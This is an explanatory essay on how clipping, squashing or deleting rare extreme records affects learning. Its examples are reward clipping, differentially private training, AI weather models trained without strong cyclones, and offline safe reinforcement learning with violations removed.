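Clipping keeps the gradient's direction but reduces its size. For a model with only one number to learn, clipping each record's gradient at δ amounts to using the Huber loss, so it would lead to the same wrong choice. Large training runs usually average the gradients of a batch before clipping, which reduces a single record's influence less but also weakens the influence of ordinary records in the same batch.

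There are good theoretical reasons to clip gradients. Zhang and colleagues proved that clipped SGD converges under heavy-tailed noise, where plain SGD may not, and that no other method can do so at a fundamentally faster rate. But clipping introduces bias, because the clipped gradient is no longer correct on average. *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (2025) shows that a higher threshold reduces this bias but lets more of the noise through. *Weak-Lᵅ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026) shows that if the thresholds are set in advance, clipped SGD is only guaranteed to get within a certain distance of the best solution, and the bias determines that distance. In practice, clipping may seldom take effect. It did so on about 1.5% and 0.5% of steps in the two phases of the K2-Horizon run, but those steps may be the ones that contain the rare extremes.

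Reward clipping changes the data that the learner sees. With the usual limits,

clipped reward = max(−1, min(1, reward))

Clipping rewards at −1 turns the −1,000 penalty into −1, so the risky action scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The learner now ranks it almost half a point above the safe action, which scores 0.5, and more training data will only reinforce that ranking. Whether clipping causes this error depends on the limit. If the lowest allowed reward is −c, the risky action scores 0.99 − 0.01c, which falls below 0.5 once c is more than 49. Clipping at −100 would therefore lead to the right choice.

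The limits of −1 and 1 come from DQN, an early system for playing Atari games. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that they let one step size work across games with very different scores. But they also hide important differences between rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost at least 100, yet *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that the clipped rewards are identical. DQN did well anyway, and *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests this is because collecting lots of rewards of any size happens to be a good strategy in many Atari games. It would be a bad strategy for a robot that earns small rewards for fast deliveries and a huge penalty for hitting someone.

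PopArt solves the problem of scale without a cap. It keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets (the values the model is learning to predict), and trains the model on

scaled target = (target − μ)/σ

Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the model's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. If w and b are that layer's weights and offset, then

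new w = (old σ/new σ) × w
new b = (old σ × b + old μ − new μ)/new σ

Subtracting the mean reward μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ only shifts and rescales the rewards, so it keeps the order of the actions and the relative gaps between them. For the risky action alone, μ is −9.01 and σ is about 99.6, so +1 becomes 0.10 and −1,000 becomes −9.95. However, rewards of 0.5 and 1 are now only 0.005 apart, so a learner may have trouble telling ordinary outcomes apart.

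The evidence for PopArt is strong. On the 57 Atari games where IMPALA collapsed without clipping, IMPALA with PopArt reached a median score of 110% of a human player's with clipping and 101% without it. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports an even larger effect on Catch, a simple game. With all rewards multiplied by 1,000, the standard algorithm A2C scored 0.002 without PopArt and 0.996 with it. But with rewards divided by 1,000, both versions played about as badly as chance.

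Other methods squash large values instead of capping them. Symlog replaces a value x with

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + |x|)

so −1,000 becomes −6.9 and 1 becomes 0.69. A larger loss always remains larger, but the gap shrinks enormously. A learner that averages the squashed values gives the risky action 0.62 and the safe one 0.41, and so chooses wrongly. A milder squash, sign(x) × (√(1 + |x|) − 1), gives 0.10 and 0.22, and so chooses correctly. The bias comes from averaging after squashing. A model that predicts the probability of each outcome can convert the outcomes back first and then take their mean, which is −9.01 again.

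| Treatment | Risky action, in original units | Safe action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9.01 | 0.5 | Safe |
| Trimmed mean, 1% from each end | 1.00 | 0.5 | Risky |
| Huber loss, δ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | Risky |
| Rewards clipped to ±1 | 0.98 | 0.5 | Risky |
| Rewards clipped to ±100 | −0.01 | 0.5 | Safe |
| PopArt | −9.01 | 0.5 | Safe |
| Symlog, averaged and converted back | 0.85 | 0.5 | Risky |
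| Square-root squash, averaged and converted back | 0.22 | 0.5 | Safe |

The table assumes that the disaster appears in the learner's data as often as it really happens. After only 100 tries of the risky action, there is a 37% chance that the −1,000 has never appeared, and then the risky action would look better in every row.

### Who pays for clipping

The best evidence on how clipping affects rare cases comes from research on privacy. Differentially private training limits how much any one record can influence a model. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each record's gradient separately and adds random noise to the sum. This restricts the influence that, according to Feldman's theory, a lone record needs for the model to learn from it.

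Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. In ordinary training, the 8s at first produced gradients about four times as long as those of the common digits, so a cap would shorten them most. The researchers then tried clipping and noise separately and together:

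| Training | Accuracy on the rare 8s |
|---|---|
| Neither clipping nor noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% |

Accuracy on the 2s, which remained common, fell only from 99% to 98% with both clipping and noise. Clipping alone did some harm to accuracy on the 8s, but most of the damage came from combining it with noise. Private training also reduced accuracy most on darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and less common groups of species, although accuracy on reptiles, a fairly small class, held up well. The digit results are limited evidence about ordinary training, because it adds no such noise and usually clips the whole batch's gradient at once.

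Clipping can do harm even without noise. Suppose 95 common records each pull a parameter up by 1, and 5 rare ones each pull it down by 30. The total is 95 − 150 = −55, so the parameter should go down. Clipping each record's pull to 1 changes the total to 95 − 5 = +90, so the parameter goes up. Capping the batch's average pull at 1 would have changed nothing, because that average is only −0.55 before clipping.

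Later work found the same pattern in real models. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) reports that researchers linked the loss of accuracy to groups with larger gradients, and *SoftAdaClip* (2025) describes how clipping shrinks the minority's gradients more, which turns the average gradient towards the majority's. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues proved for a theoretical model that error is much higher on rare, unusual examples than overall, and that clipping and noise together make such examples harder to memorise. By contrast, *Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that a lower clipping threshold delayed the gap between groups because DP-SGD needs less noise when each record has less influence, a benefit that ordinary training does not get.

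Some of the harm from clipping is avoidable. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a minimum for clipping thresholds that adjust during training, which significantly improved accuracy on the worst-served class. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, instead weight each group's records according to how much clipping has distorted that group's gradients. Their method needs group labels, so, like the class quotas used in pruning, it can't protect unlabelled near misses.

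## Weather models trained without strong cyclones

Deleting extremes from the training data goes further than clipping them. Sun and colleagues tested deletion most directly, by comparing a weather model trained without strong cyclones with the same model trained on all the data.

The model was FourCastNet, a neural network from Nvidia. It takes 20 variables that describe the state of the global atmosphere and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast to several days. The researchers trained it on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

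### Five training sets

The stronger a tropical cyclone is, the lower the air pressure at its centre. The researchers removed every global snapshot in which the pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, along with the two snapshots before it. In ERA5, 988 hPa roughly marks the start of Category 3. This cut removed a quarter of the archive. They also prepared a random control and two sets that lacked strong storms from only one ocean:

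| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| noTC | All snapshots with a strong tropical cyclone |
| Rand | As many snapshots as in noTC, at random, but none with a strong cyclone |
| noWP | Snapshots with a strong cyclone in the western Pacific |
| noNA | Snapshots with a strong cyclone in the North Atlantic |

The random control tests whether noTC did badly because it had a quarter less data. The control is just as small and has the same mix of seasons, but it kept all the storm snapshots, so they made up about a third of it, compared with a quarter of the full archive. It therefore does not show what happens when random deletion also removes some of the storm snapshots.

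Results also depend partly on chance, because each network starts training from random parameters. The researchers trained five models on each set, 25 in all, and each model took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, counting a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. ERA5 shows cyclones as weaker than they were, so the true number of Category 5 storms in those years was higher. One batch of forecasts began a day before each storm passed 988 hPa, and another a day after. For each training set, five models ran from 51 slightly different starting conditions, giving 255 forecasts per storm in each batch.

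### Every forecast said the hurricane would weaken

Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023. The full-archive and random-control models forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their runs took the pressure below 970 hPa. In every run from the models trained without strong storms, Lee weakened from the start and then recovered very slowly. Its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days in these runs, while in ERA5 it fell to about 960 hPa.

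The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began before the storm passed 988 hPa, the noTC models had some skill for the first day. Then the storm reached the limit of their training data, and the predicted strengthening slowed sharply. When a forecast began after that point, the storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training set, and the models predicted that it would weaken. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to fail.

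Forecasters usually treat agreement between runs as a reason for confidence, but for Lee all the runs agreed on the wrong answer. In a plain-language account of the work, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues say the model stayed within the range of weather it had learned and predicted mild conditions with high confidence.

Ordinary checks would not have caught this. The noTC models matched the others on average error, both globally and in the tropics. They also did as well on Category 1 and 2 storms and predicted the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well as the models trained on the full archive. Tracks depend mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't rare. The global average is even less informative because cyclones cover so little of the map. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* reports that they occupy about 0.5% of grid points in climate simulations.

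### Which other storms helped

The noTC archive still contained very low pressures. Winter storms outside the tropics often have pressures below 988 hPa, and some are as deep as a Category 5 cyclone is in ERA5. An audit that compared only the range of pressures before and after filtering would have found little missing.

Mid-latitude storms didn't help because they work differently from tropical cyclones. They get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas a tropical cyclone gets its energy from rising moist air and the heat released as its water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds are close to the centre. In the tropics, wind speed rises markedly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, but further north very low pressure often comes with fairly light winds. FourCastNet learns how all 20 variables change together, so it learns little about hurricanes from low pressure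 that occurs with a different pattern of wind and heat.

Strong cyclones from another ocean were much more useful. The models trained without western Pacific storms (noWP) forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm tested there, and the models trained without North Atlantic storms (noNA) did the same in the Atlantic. Many of these forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. The noWP models did about as well as the full models on 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms and generally worse on the rest, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. The western Pacific is the harder test because its cyclones made up about 51% of what the global cut removed, compared with about 9% for the North Atlantic. The noNA models therefore still had most of the world's strong storms. The transfer surprised the researchers because the inputs implicitly encode a storm's location, so a network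 could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

Another possible explanation for the noTC failure is that the network never learned the physics of a cyclone. Sun and colleagues tested this with the gradient-wind balance, which real cyclones obey closely above the lowest layer of air:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the wind around it, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of low pressure, and the right side is the outward push on the circling air. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the noTC and full models departed from this balance by similar amounts. The full models still forecast strong cyclones reasonably well, so this departure can't be the main reason that noTC failed. The researchers conclude that noTC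 failed because its archive had no tropical storms of similar strength.

### Dubai's rain

The cyclone experiment grew out of an unexpectedly good forecast of a flood. In April 2024 a storm over Dubai caused five deaths and about $3 billion in insured losses. According to the ERA5 reanalysis, an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours across a box 100 km wide around the city. The highest figure for that box in the training data of GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast nevertheless forecast 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead.

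They distinguish two ways a model might manage this. It could extrapolate from weaker storms in the same area, or it could learn from equally violent storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. The training data contained many storms of the same type at similar latitudes with at least as much rain as Dubai's, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The researchers also calculated how sensitive GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai was to small changes in the weather at every other place on the map. Conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific had some influence, even on a six-hour forecast.

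That is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment, because a sensitivity map shows which of today's conditions affect a forecast but gives little evidence of which past storms the model learned from. The direct test would be to retrain GraphCast without the similar storms, but the researchers judged that this would take too much computation. If they are right about translocation, a filter that removed violent rainstorms in one part of the world could worsen warnings in another.

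GraphCast did much worse on storms that were extreme by global standards. The five heaviest rainstorms of this type from 2020 to 2023 each brought at least 90 mm in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, even though it had trained on heavier storms. The cause may be rarity, or it may be that neural networks learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail, which smooths out small areas of intense rain. Another model, FuXi, predicted about 25 mm for the Dubai storm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. The storm was equally rare in both cases, so smoothing probably caused most of the five-day shortfall.

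### How far the deletion result goes

Sun and colleagues tested one kind of event and one model, which they chose partly because it needed little compute to train. They speculate that other AI weather models have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way. Models might be able to learn some other kinds of extremes from milder examples.

The size of the cut matters more for anyone preparing data. A typical outlier filter removes the top 1% or 0.1%. This one removed a quarter of all snapshots and everything from Category 3 upwards, so the models had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5 with no examples in between. A filter that removed only the Category 5 storms would leave a smaller gap, but the experiment doesn't show how well a model would extrapolate across it. Reweighting couldn't have helped noTC, because its training data had no strong tropical cyclones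 to give more weight to, although adding simulated ones might help.

An older and much simpler experiment had a similar result. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 test on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations. A network trained on the system's full range of behaviour reproduced it almost perfectly. When the researchers removed part of that range from the training data, the network did very badly on that part.

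*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a possible counterexample, a rainfall generator called *StormGen*. Its developers excluded from its training data the 96 storm periods in southeast Texas with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen still generated many storms in the excluded range, some approaching the longest and most intense of the excluded storms. But the developers gave it each storm's opening rainfall and set it to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecast model has to predict whether a storm will become extreme. Generating a plausible violent storm is also easier than predicting what a particular one will do. Still, the result suggests that removing extremes from training data doesn't necessarily prevent a model from producing them.

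In *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?*, Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that more closely resembles outlier filtering. They mask only the upper tail of rainfall in a simulation of western Europe's climate, train a model on the rest, and compare the heaviest rain it produces with the heaviest in the original simulation. Their conference abstract reports no results.

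### The dispute over records

Deletion experiments take a lot of computing, so most researchers instead test models on weather that broke the records in the training data. The largest such study is Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month at every grid point on land outside Antarctica. Weather in 2020 broke these records in 162,751 cases of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind. One heatwave can account for many of these cases, since it breaks records at neighbouring points.

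Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a high-resolution, physics-based forecast from the European weather centre, ECMWF. Across all weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

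Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons of AI and physics-based forecasts of extreme weather. In the few that deal with records, the physics-based models generally do better, though some cases are mixed. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States and the temperature fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than operational physics-based models, but they didn't reproduce the sharp drop in temperature. Messori and colleagues also note that nearly all the tests on records used AI models that give a single forecast and were trained to reduce squared error.

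### Why squared loss mutes extremes

Squared loss pulls a weather forecast towards the mean, as it did the delivery robot's estimate. Suppose that today's weather pattern leads to 32 °C in five days' time with 80% probability and to 42 °C with 20% probability. The forecast that minimises expected squared loss is 0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 42 = 34 °C. If the authorities issue warnings at 38 °C, this model will never trigger one, even though the forecast is based on the correct odds and no hot days were removed from the training data. Squared loss also penalises a forecast twice for putting an intense storm in slightly the wrong place, once for the storm that didn't happen there and once for the storm it missed, so a blurred forecast scores better.

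Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that this makes comparisons like Zhang's unfair. HRES is a single run of a physical model and doesn't average over possible outcomes, so it can forecast the full 42 °C.

A small calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that a physical run's temperature anomaly (its distance from normal) and the real anomaly both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and that the correlation between them is 0.8. The forecast that minimises squared loss is then simply 0.8 times the run's anomaly. The errors below are root mean squares:

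| Forecast | Error, all days | Average forecast when the real anomaly is +15 °C | Error on those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical run | 3.2 °C | +12 °C | 4.2 °C |
| 0.8 × physical run | 3.0 °C | +9.6 °C | 5.9 °C |

The second forecast contains the same information as the first. It does better over all days but worse on the hottest ones, and its shortfall grows in proportion to the heat. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, but that alone doesn't prove that AI models fail to extrapolate.

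Zhang and colleagues also raised and lowered each model's forecasts by varying amounts and counted how many records it caught and how many false alarms it gave. HRES still did better than the AI models. If the AI forecasts were only muted, raising them should have made up for most of the difference. Scoring forecasts only when a record occurs also favours any model that exaggerates, but HRES kept its lead over GraphCast when the cases were chosen by the two models' forecasts instead.

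*Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) found a similar split in forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead. Six AI models that give single forecasts beat physics-based systems on several standard measures, but they generally predicted fewer cases of extreme heat correctly than ECMWF's system did, largely because many of the AI models smoothed their forecasts too much.

### Whole ensembles on record heat

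Wessel and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give a range of outcomes and their probabilities. They tested two AI ensembles, GenCast and FGN, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. They then counted the records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, which means that a forecaster relying on it would have had no hint of them:

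| Ensemble | Share of heat records above every member |
|---|---|
| ECMWF, as issued | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, after statistical correction | 9–16% |
| FGN | 9–17% |
| GenCast | 11–21% |

The ranges cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. The AI ensembles had 64 and 56 members, compared with ECMWF's 50, so they were slightly more likely to have at least one member reach a record. The difference in size can't explain much of the gap, because the corrected ECMWF ensemble had only 51 members and missed as few records as FGN.

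The correction is a simple statistical adjustment based on earlier forecasts, so the raw ensemble's high miss rate doesn't show that physics-based forecasting can't anticipate record heat. But the corrected ensemble caught records partly by predicting about 40% more of them than occurred, while the two AI ensembles predicted close to the right number. On the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts, FGN improved on the raw ECMWF ensemble by 24% for records three days ahead, GenCast by 21% and the statistical correction by 14%.

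These results depend partly on which dataset is treated as the truth. The table uses ECMWF's own high-resolution analysis, which contains 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles lose most of their lead, and the physics-based ensemble gives better probabilities for records at some hours. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models do better again, though by a smaller margin than in the table. In that comparison, the AI ensembles missed 50–52% of records entirely, and ECMWF's ensemble missed 62–63%.

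For record heat, the best current evidence favours probabilistic AI models over ECMWF's raw ensemble. That evidence covers one year and one variable, and temperature is smoother and easier to predict than rain or hurricane winds. On cyclones, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* found that FGN and GenCast made peak winds too weak at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble came closer. Neither AI model is trained on plain squared loss to produce one average forecast, so the muting described above can't be the whole explanation. Their storms were about as strong as those in ERA5, which understates cyclone winds, even though both models had received further training on a sharper dataset.

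None of this overturns the deletion result, because Sun and colleagues compare versions of one model that differ only in their training data, whereas Wessel and colleagues compare AI models with a rival system. All 25 FourCastNet models give single forecasts and were trained with the same method, so any muting affects them all. The models trained on the full data made Category 5 storms somewhat too weak but forecast their strengthening fairly well from either starting point. In the models trained without strong storms, strengthening slowed dramatically near 988 hPa, and storms that had already passed that point at the start of the forecast weakened.

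Forecasting record heat is also a much milder test than forecasting a class of storm missing from the training data. A record temperature for 6 a.m. in May may be ordinary for the same place in July, or for somewhere nearer the equator in May. GenCast and FGN trained on archives that still contained such temperatures from other months and places, much as the noWP models still had Atlantic hurricanes. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out a failure to extrapolate, and they recommend retraining models without extreme events to find out how much good forecasts depend on similar events in the archive.

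## Offline reinforcement learning with failures removed

A robot that learns by copying logged actions may reproduce the crashes in the log, so its engineers have a reason to delete failures from the training data. Forecasters don't have this reason to remove hurricanes, because training a weather model on hurricanes doesn't cause them.

### The case for keeping only the best runs

Suppose the delivery robot's log contains 1,000 trips through a narrow doorway. On 700 of them the robot slows down and gets through, and on the other 300 it cuts the corner and hits the frame. A policy trained by behaviour cloning will cut the corner about 30% of the time. If the engineers delete the 300 failed trips before training, the policy will slow down every time.

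Return filtering, the general form of this idea, ranks trajectories by return, the total reward of a run, and keeps only the best for the policy to imitate. Robotics teams routinely make a similar selection by training on successful runs, which Attarian, Ruan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* as perhaps the most widely used way to adapt a robot to new tasks.

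Experiments support the worry about copying. In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) trained policies to imitate logged high-reward runs that varied in safety, and the policies earned high rewards at a high safety cost. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm, to train simulated robots to cross cluttered rooms. Robots trained only on successful runs collided on 12.33% of test runs, compared with 14.80% for robots whose training data also included collisions.

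The doorway filter works because cutting the corner always fails. Filtering by results is much less safe when a reckless action usually succeeds. Take the earlier choice between a risky action, which gives +1 with 99% probability and −1,000 otherwise, and a safe one that always gives 0.5. Suppose a log contains 1,000 examples of each, including ten disasters, and a filter keeps the best half by reward. It keeps the 990 lucky risky actions and only 10 safe ones. A policy cloned from these takes the risky action 99% of the time, for an average reward of about −8.9. Cloning the whole log would give about −4.3. The filter roughly doubles the expected loss because it ranks each action by a single outcome.

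### How one collision marks the records before it

A critic can avoid this mistake because it estimates an action's average outcome. But its training data must include bad outcomes, especially if it is to recognise infeasible states, where the robot is still safe but can no longer avoid a violation.

The safety critic that Xue and colleagues study estimates a feasible value for each state. Let h be −1 in a safe state and +1 in a violation. Then

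V(s) = the minimum, over all policies, of the highest h that the robot will ever reach from s

V is −1 if at least one policy keeps the robot safe forever, and +1 if none does. A robot sliding towards a wall too fast to stop has h = −1 and V = +1.

No algorithm can try every policy, so the critic learns an approximation from single steps in the log. For an action a that takes the robot from state s to state s′, it fits

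Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ × max{h(s), V(s′)}

where V(s′) is the lowest Q of any action available in s′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot is sliding into the wall. At the collision, Q is 1. One step earlier it is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, and k steps earlier it is −1 + 2 × 0.9ᵏ. This stays above zero, the threshold for danger, for the six steps before the collision. With γ = 0.99 it stays above zero for 68.

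One recorded collision can therefore change the rating of many records that look harmless on their own. If the engineers delete it, h is −1 everywhere in the log, and Q = −1 everywhere solves the equation exactly. The critic then rates every state as safe with no error on its data, so more data of the same kind won't correct it.

### Seventeen tasks without violations

Xue and colleagues tested this by deleting all unsafe data from the training logs of 17 simulated tasks. In twelve of the tasks, a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes objects while avoiding hazards. In the other five, it earns more reward for moving faster but must stay below a speed limit.

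The researchers' own method, PROCO, tries to compensate for the missing violations. A language model is given a written description of what is dangerous and writes a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe, erring on the side of caution. The program should flag all of 100 real violations that the researchers held back for this check, and between 10% and 30% of the safe log. If it doesn't, the language model revises it. On one task, the first version flagged 2% of the safe records and the second flagged 40%, so the language model then used distances between those in the first two versions.

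PROCO also trains networks on the log to predict the robot's next state. It uses them to simulate one step from logged states with slightly randomised actions, and keeps the steps that the program labels unsafe. The safety critic trains on these synthetic violations and on the relabelled log, but the policy imitates only real, safe records.

The table gives averages over the 17 tasks. A reward of 0 matches the lowest return in the dataset and 1 matches the highest. The researchers count a task as safe if the cost is at most 1, which corresponds to a total cost of 10 in an episode. A "safe" robot may therefore still break the rules occasionally.

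| Method | Reward | Cost | Safe tasks | Reward with PROCO | Cost with PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 | – | – | – |
| CDT | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 | – | – | – |
| CCAC | 0.08 | 12.55 | 3 | – | – | – |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |
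| CPQ | 0.39 | 17.58 | 1 | 0.09 | 4.33 | 4 |
| BCQ-Lagrange | 0.43 | 8.66 | 1 | 0.33 | 3.08 | 2 |
| COptiDICE | 0.26 | 3.37 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.95 | 1 |

Without PROCO, no method was safe on more than three tasks. Behaviour cloning had a lower average cost than every other method except COptiDICE. This makes sense if a safety critic trained without violations is useless, because methods that optimise reward would then have nothing in training to restrain them. But cloning wasn't safe on any task, although every record it copied was safe. Small copying errors can take a robot into situations that the log doesn't cover, and some of the logged states may already have been infeasible.

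FISOR is the most informative case because it uses the feasible value described above. In another test, a robot had to run around a circle without crossing the boundaries on either side. FISOR's critic did not distinguish states near the boundaries from other states, and the robot often crossed them. With PROCO, the robot never crossed them, performing about as well as it did with FISOR trained on many real violations.

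The safer robots earned much less reward. FISOR's average reward fell by 72%, from 0.50 to 0.14, and LSPC's fell by half. On five of the 15 tasks where FISOR with PROCO was safe, its reward was 0.03 or less, so the robot did about as badly as the worst run in the data. A robot that never moved would also pass the safety test. The trade-off was better on the speed-limit task for a robot called HalfCheetah, where the cost fell from 16.13 to zero and the reward fell from 1.03 to 0.48.

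### Putting some violations back

The researchers then restored a random 10% of the unsafe data, using three different selections. FISOR's average cost fell from 10.70 to about 6.9, but it was still safe on only one or two tasks. PROCO's cost rose from 0.60 to about 0.75, and its number of safe tasks fell from 15 to 11 with each selection. Several tasks were close to the limit, so the drop in safe tasks may exaggerate the change. PROCO remained much safer than FISOR while violations were scarce. With all the unsafe data restored, choosing between the two meant trading off safety and reward.

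Unlike the weather experiment, this one has no control that lost the same amount of data at random. Deleting unsafe records makes the log smaller and may also remove places and fast manoeuvres that appear only in unsafe runs. Some of FISOR's high cost may come from those losses, but measuring how much would require such a control.

PROCO's variants offer some indirect evidence that the main problem was missing information about danger and that the shortage of data mattered less. One version simulated nothing and only relabelled safe records as unsafe if they were too close to danger, which brought the average cost down to 1.27. Simulating violations without relabelling the log gave 1.01, and doing both gave 0.60. Much of what the critic needed was already in the log as near misses with a recorded cost of zero. However, a cautious labelling program may make any robot timid, whatever its log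 contains, and the version that only relabelled earned a reward of just 0.19.

PROCO also doesn't quite learn without violations. When the researchers skipped the checks against the 100 held-back records and the safe log, the average cost rose to 1.45. The quality of the simulated steps depends on the networks that predict them, and simulating five steps ahead instead of one raised the cost to 4.41. Nearly all of the increase came from the navigation tasks, where movement is harder to predict.

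### Successes and failures in equal numbers

Attarian and colleagues ran a comparison that kept the amount of data fixed. They started with π0.5, a general-purpose robot model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and adapted it to simulated household tasks such as closing a drawer or stacking bowls. They let it attempt each task until they had at least 500 successes and 1,000 failures.

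Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate successful runs. Steering leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate critic to nudge its actions towards those more likely to succeed. With 500 successful runs per task, both methods improved the robot's performance by about the same amount. When the critic instead trained on 500 runs that included failures, steering beat fine-tuning. It did better still when the critic trained on the original 500 successes plus 1,000 failures.

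The first of those gains can't come from extra data, since the number of runs was the same. A likely reason is that every run in a success-only set ends with the same reward, 1. The critic's target for each step is this reward discounted by 0.99 per remaining step, so it can learn only how soon success will come. It has no examples of actions that make a run fail.

In tests on a real robot arm, with four tasks and 20 trials of each, the mixed critic helped but a critic trained only on successes gave no benefit. Attarian and colleagues also compared several ways of training the critic on a fixed log and found little difference between them, so the choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

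But the experiments measured how often robots completed their tasks, and failures were common enough to collect a thousand per task. The result is good evidence that critics learn from the contrast between successes and failures. It is much weaker evidence about an accident that happens once in 10,000 runs, because even an unfiltered log may contain only one or two examples.

### Reward models that mistake motion for progress

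Developers increasingly use a reward model to score a robot's behaviour from video and a written instruction, and then train the robot to raise its score. An error in the reward model can therefore become an error in what the robot tries to do. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three such models on videos of real robots that people had already judged, and checked how often each model preferred the same run as the human evaluator:

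| Task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 72–77% |
| Using tools | 52–62% |
| Guessing at random | 50% |

In one video, a robot has to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models keep giving high scores. In another video, nuts spill outside the plate while two of the models raise their scores frame by frame.

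This is unsurprising given how one of them, ReWind, is trained. It learns from expert demonstrations to give frame t of a T-frame video a score of t/T, so a frame halfway through a successful run should score 0.5. It also learns to give low scores to artificial failures made by altering successful videos. A real robot that knocks over a bowl while moving steadily towards its goal looks more like the successful videos than the altered ones.

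Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of data on real failures, which robotics teams often filter out or never publish. They tested whether adding information about failures would help GVL, which uses GPT-5 to score video. Written descriptions of typical failures barely helped. Adding videos of those failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding frame-by-frame scores for the failed runs improved it by about 10% even on the hardest tasks.

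So examples of failure help, but this doesn't prove that deleting them caused the problem. Nobody trained the same reward model with and without failures. GPT-5 has presumably encountered plenty of accidents in its training data. The researchers raise this objection themselves and answer that general web data seldom includes robot failures that people have judged. The models also tend to reward visible progress, which could cause the same errors even with more failures in the data. The failures shown to GVL came from the benchmark's own feedback on the test tasks, so the gain may be smaller on a new task.

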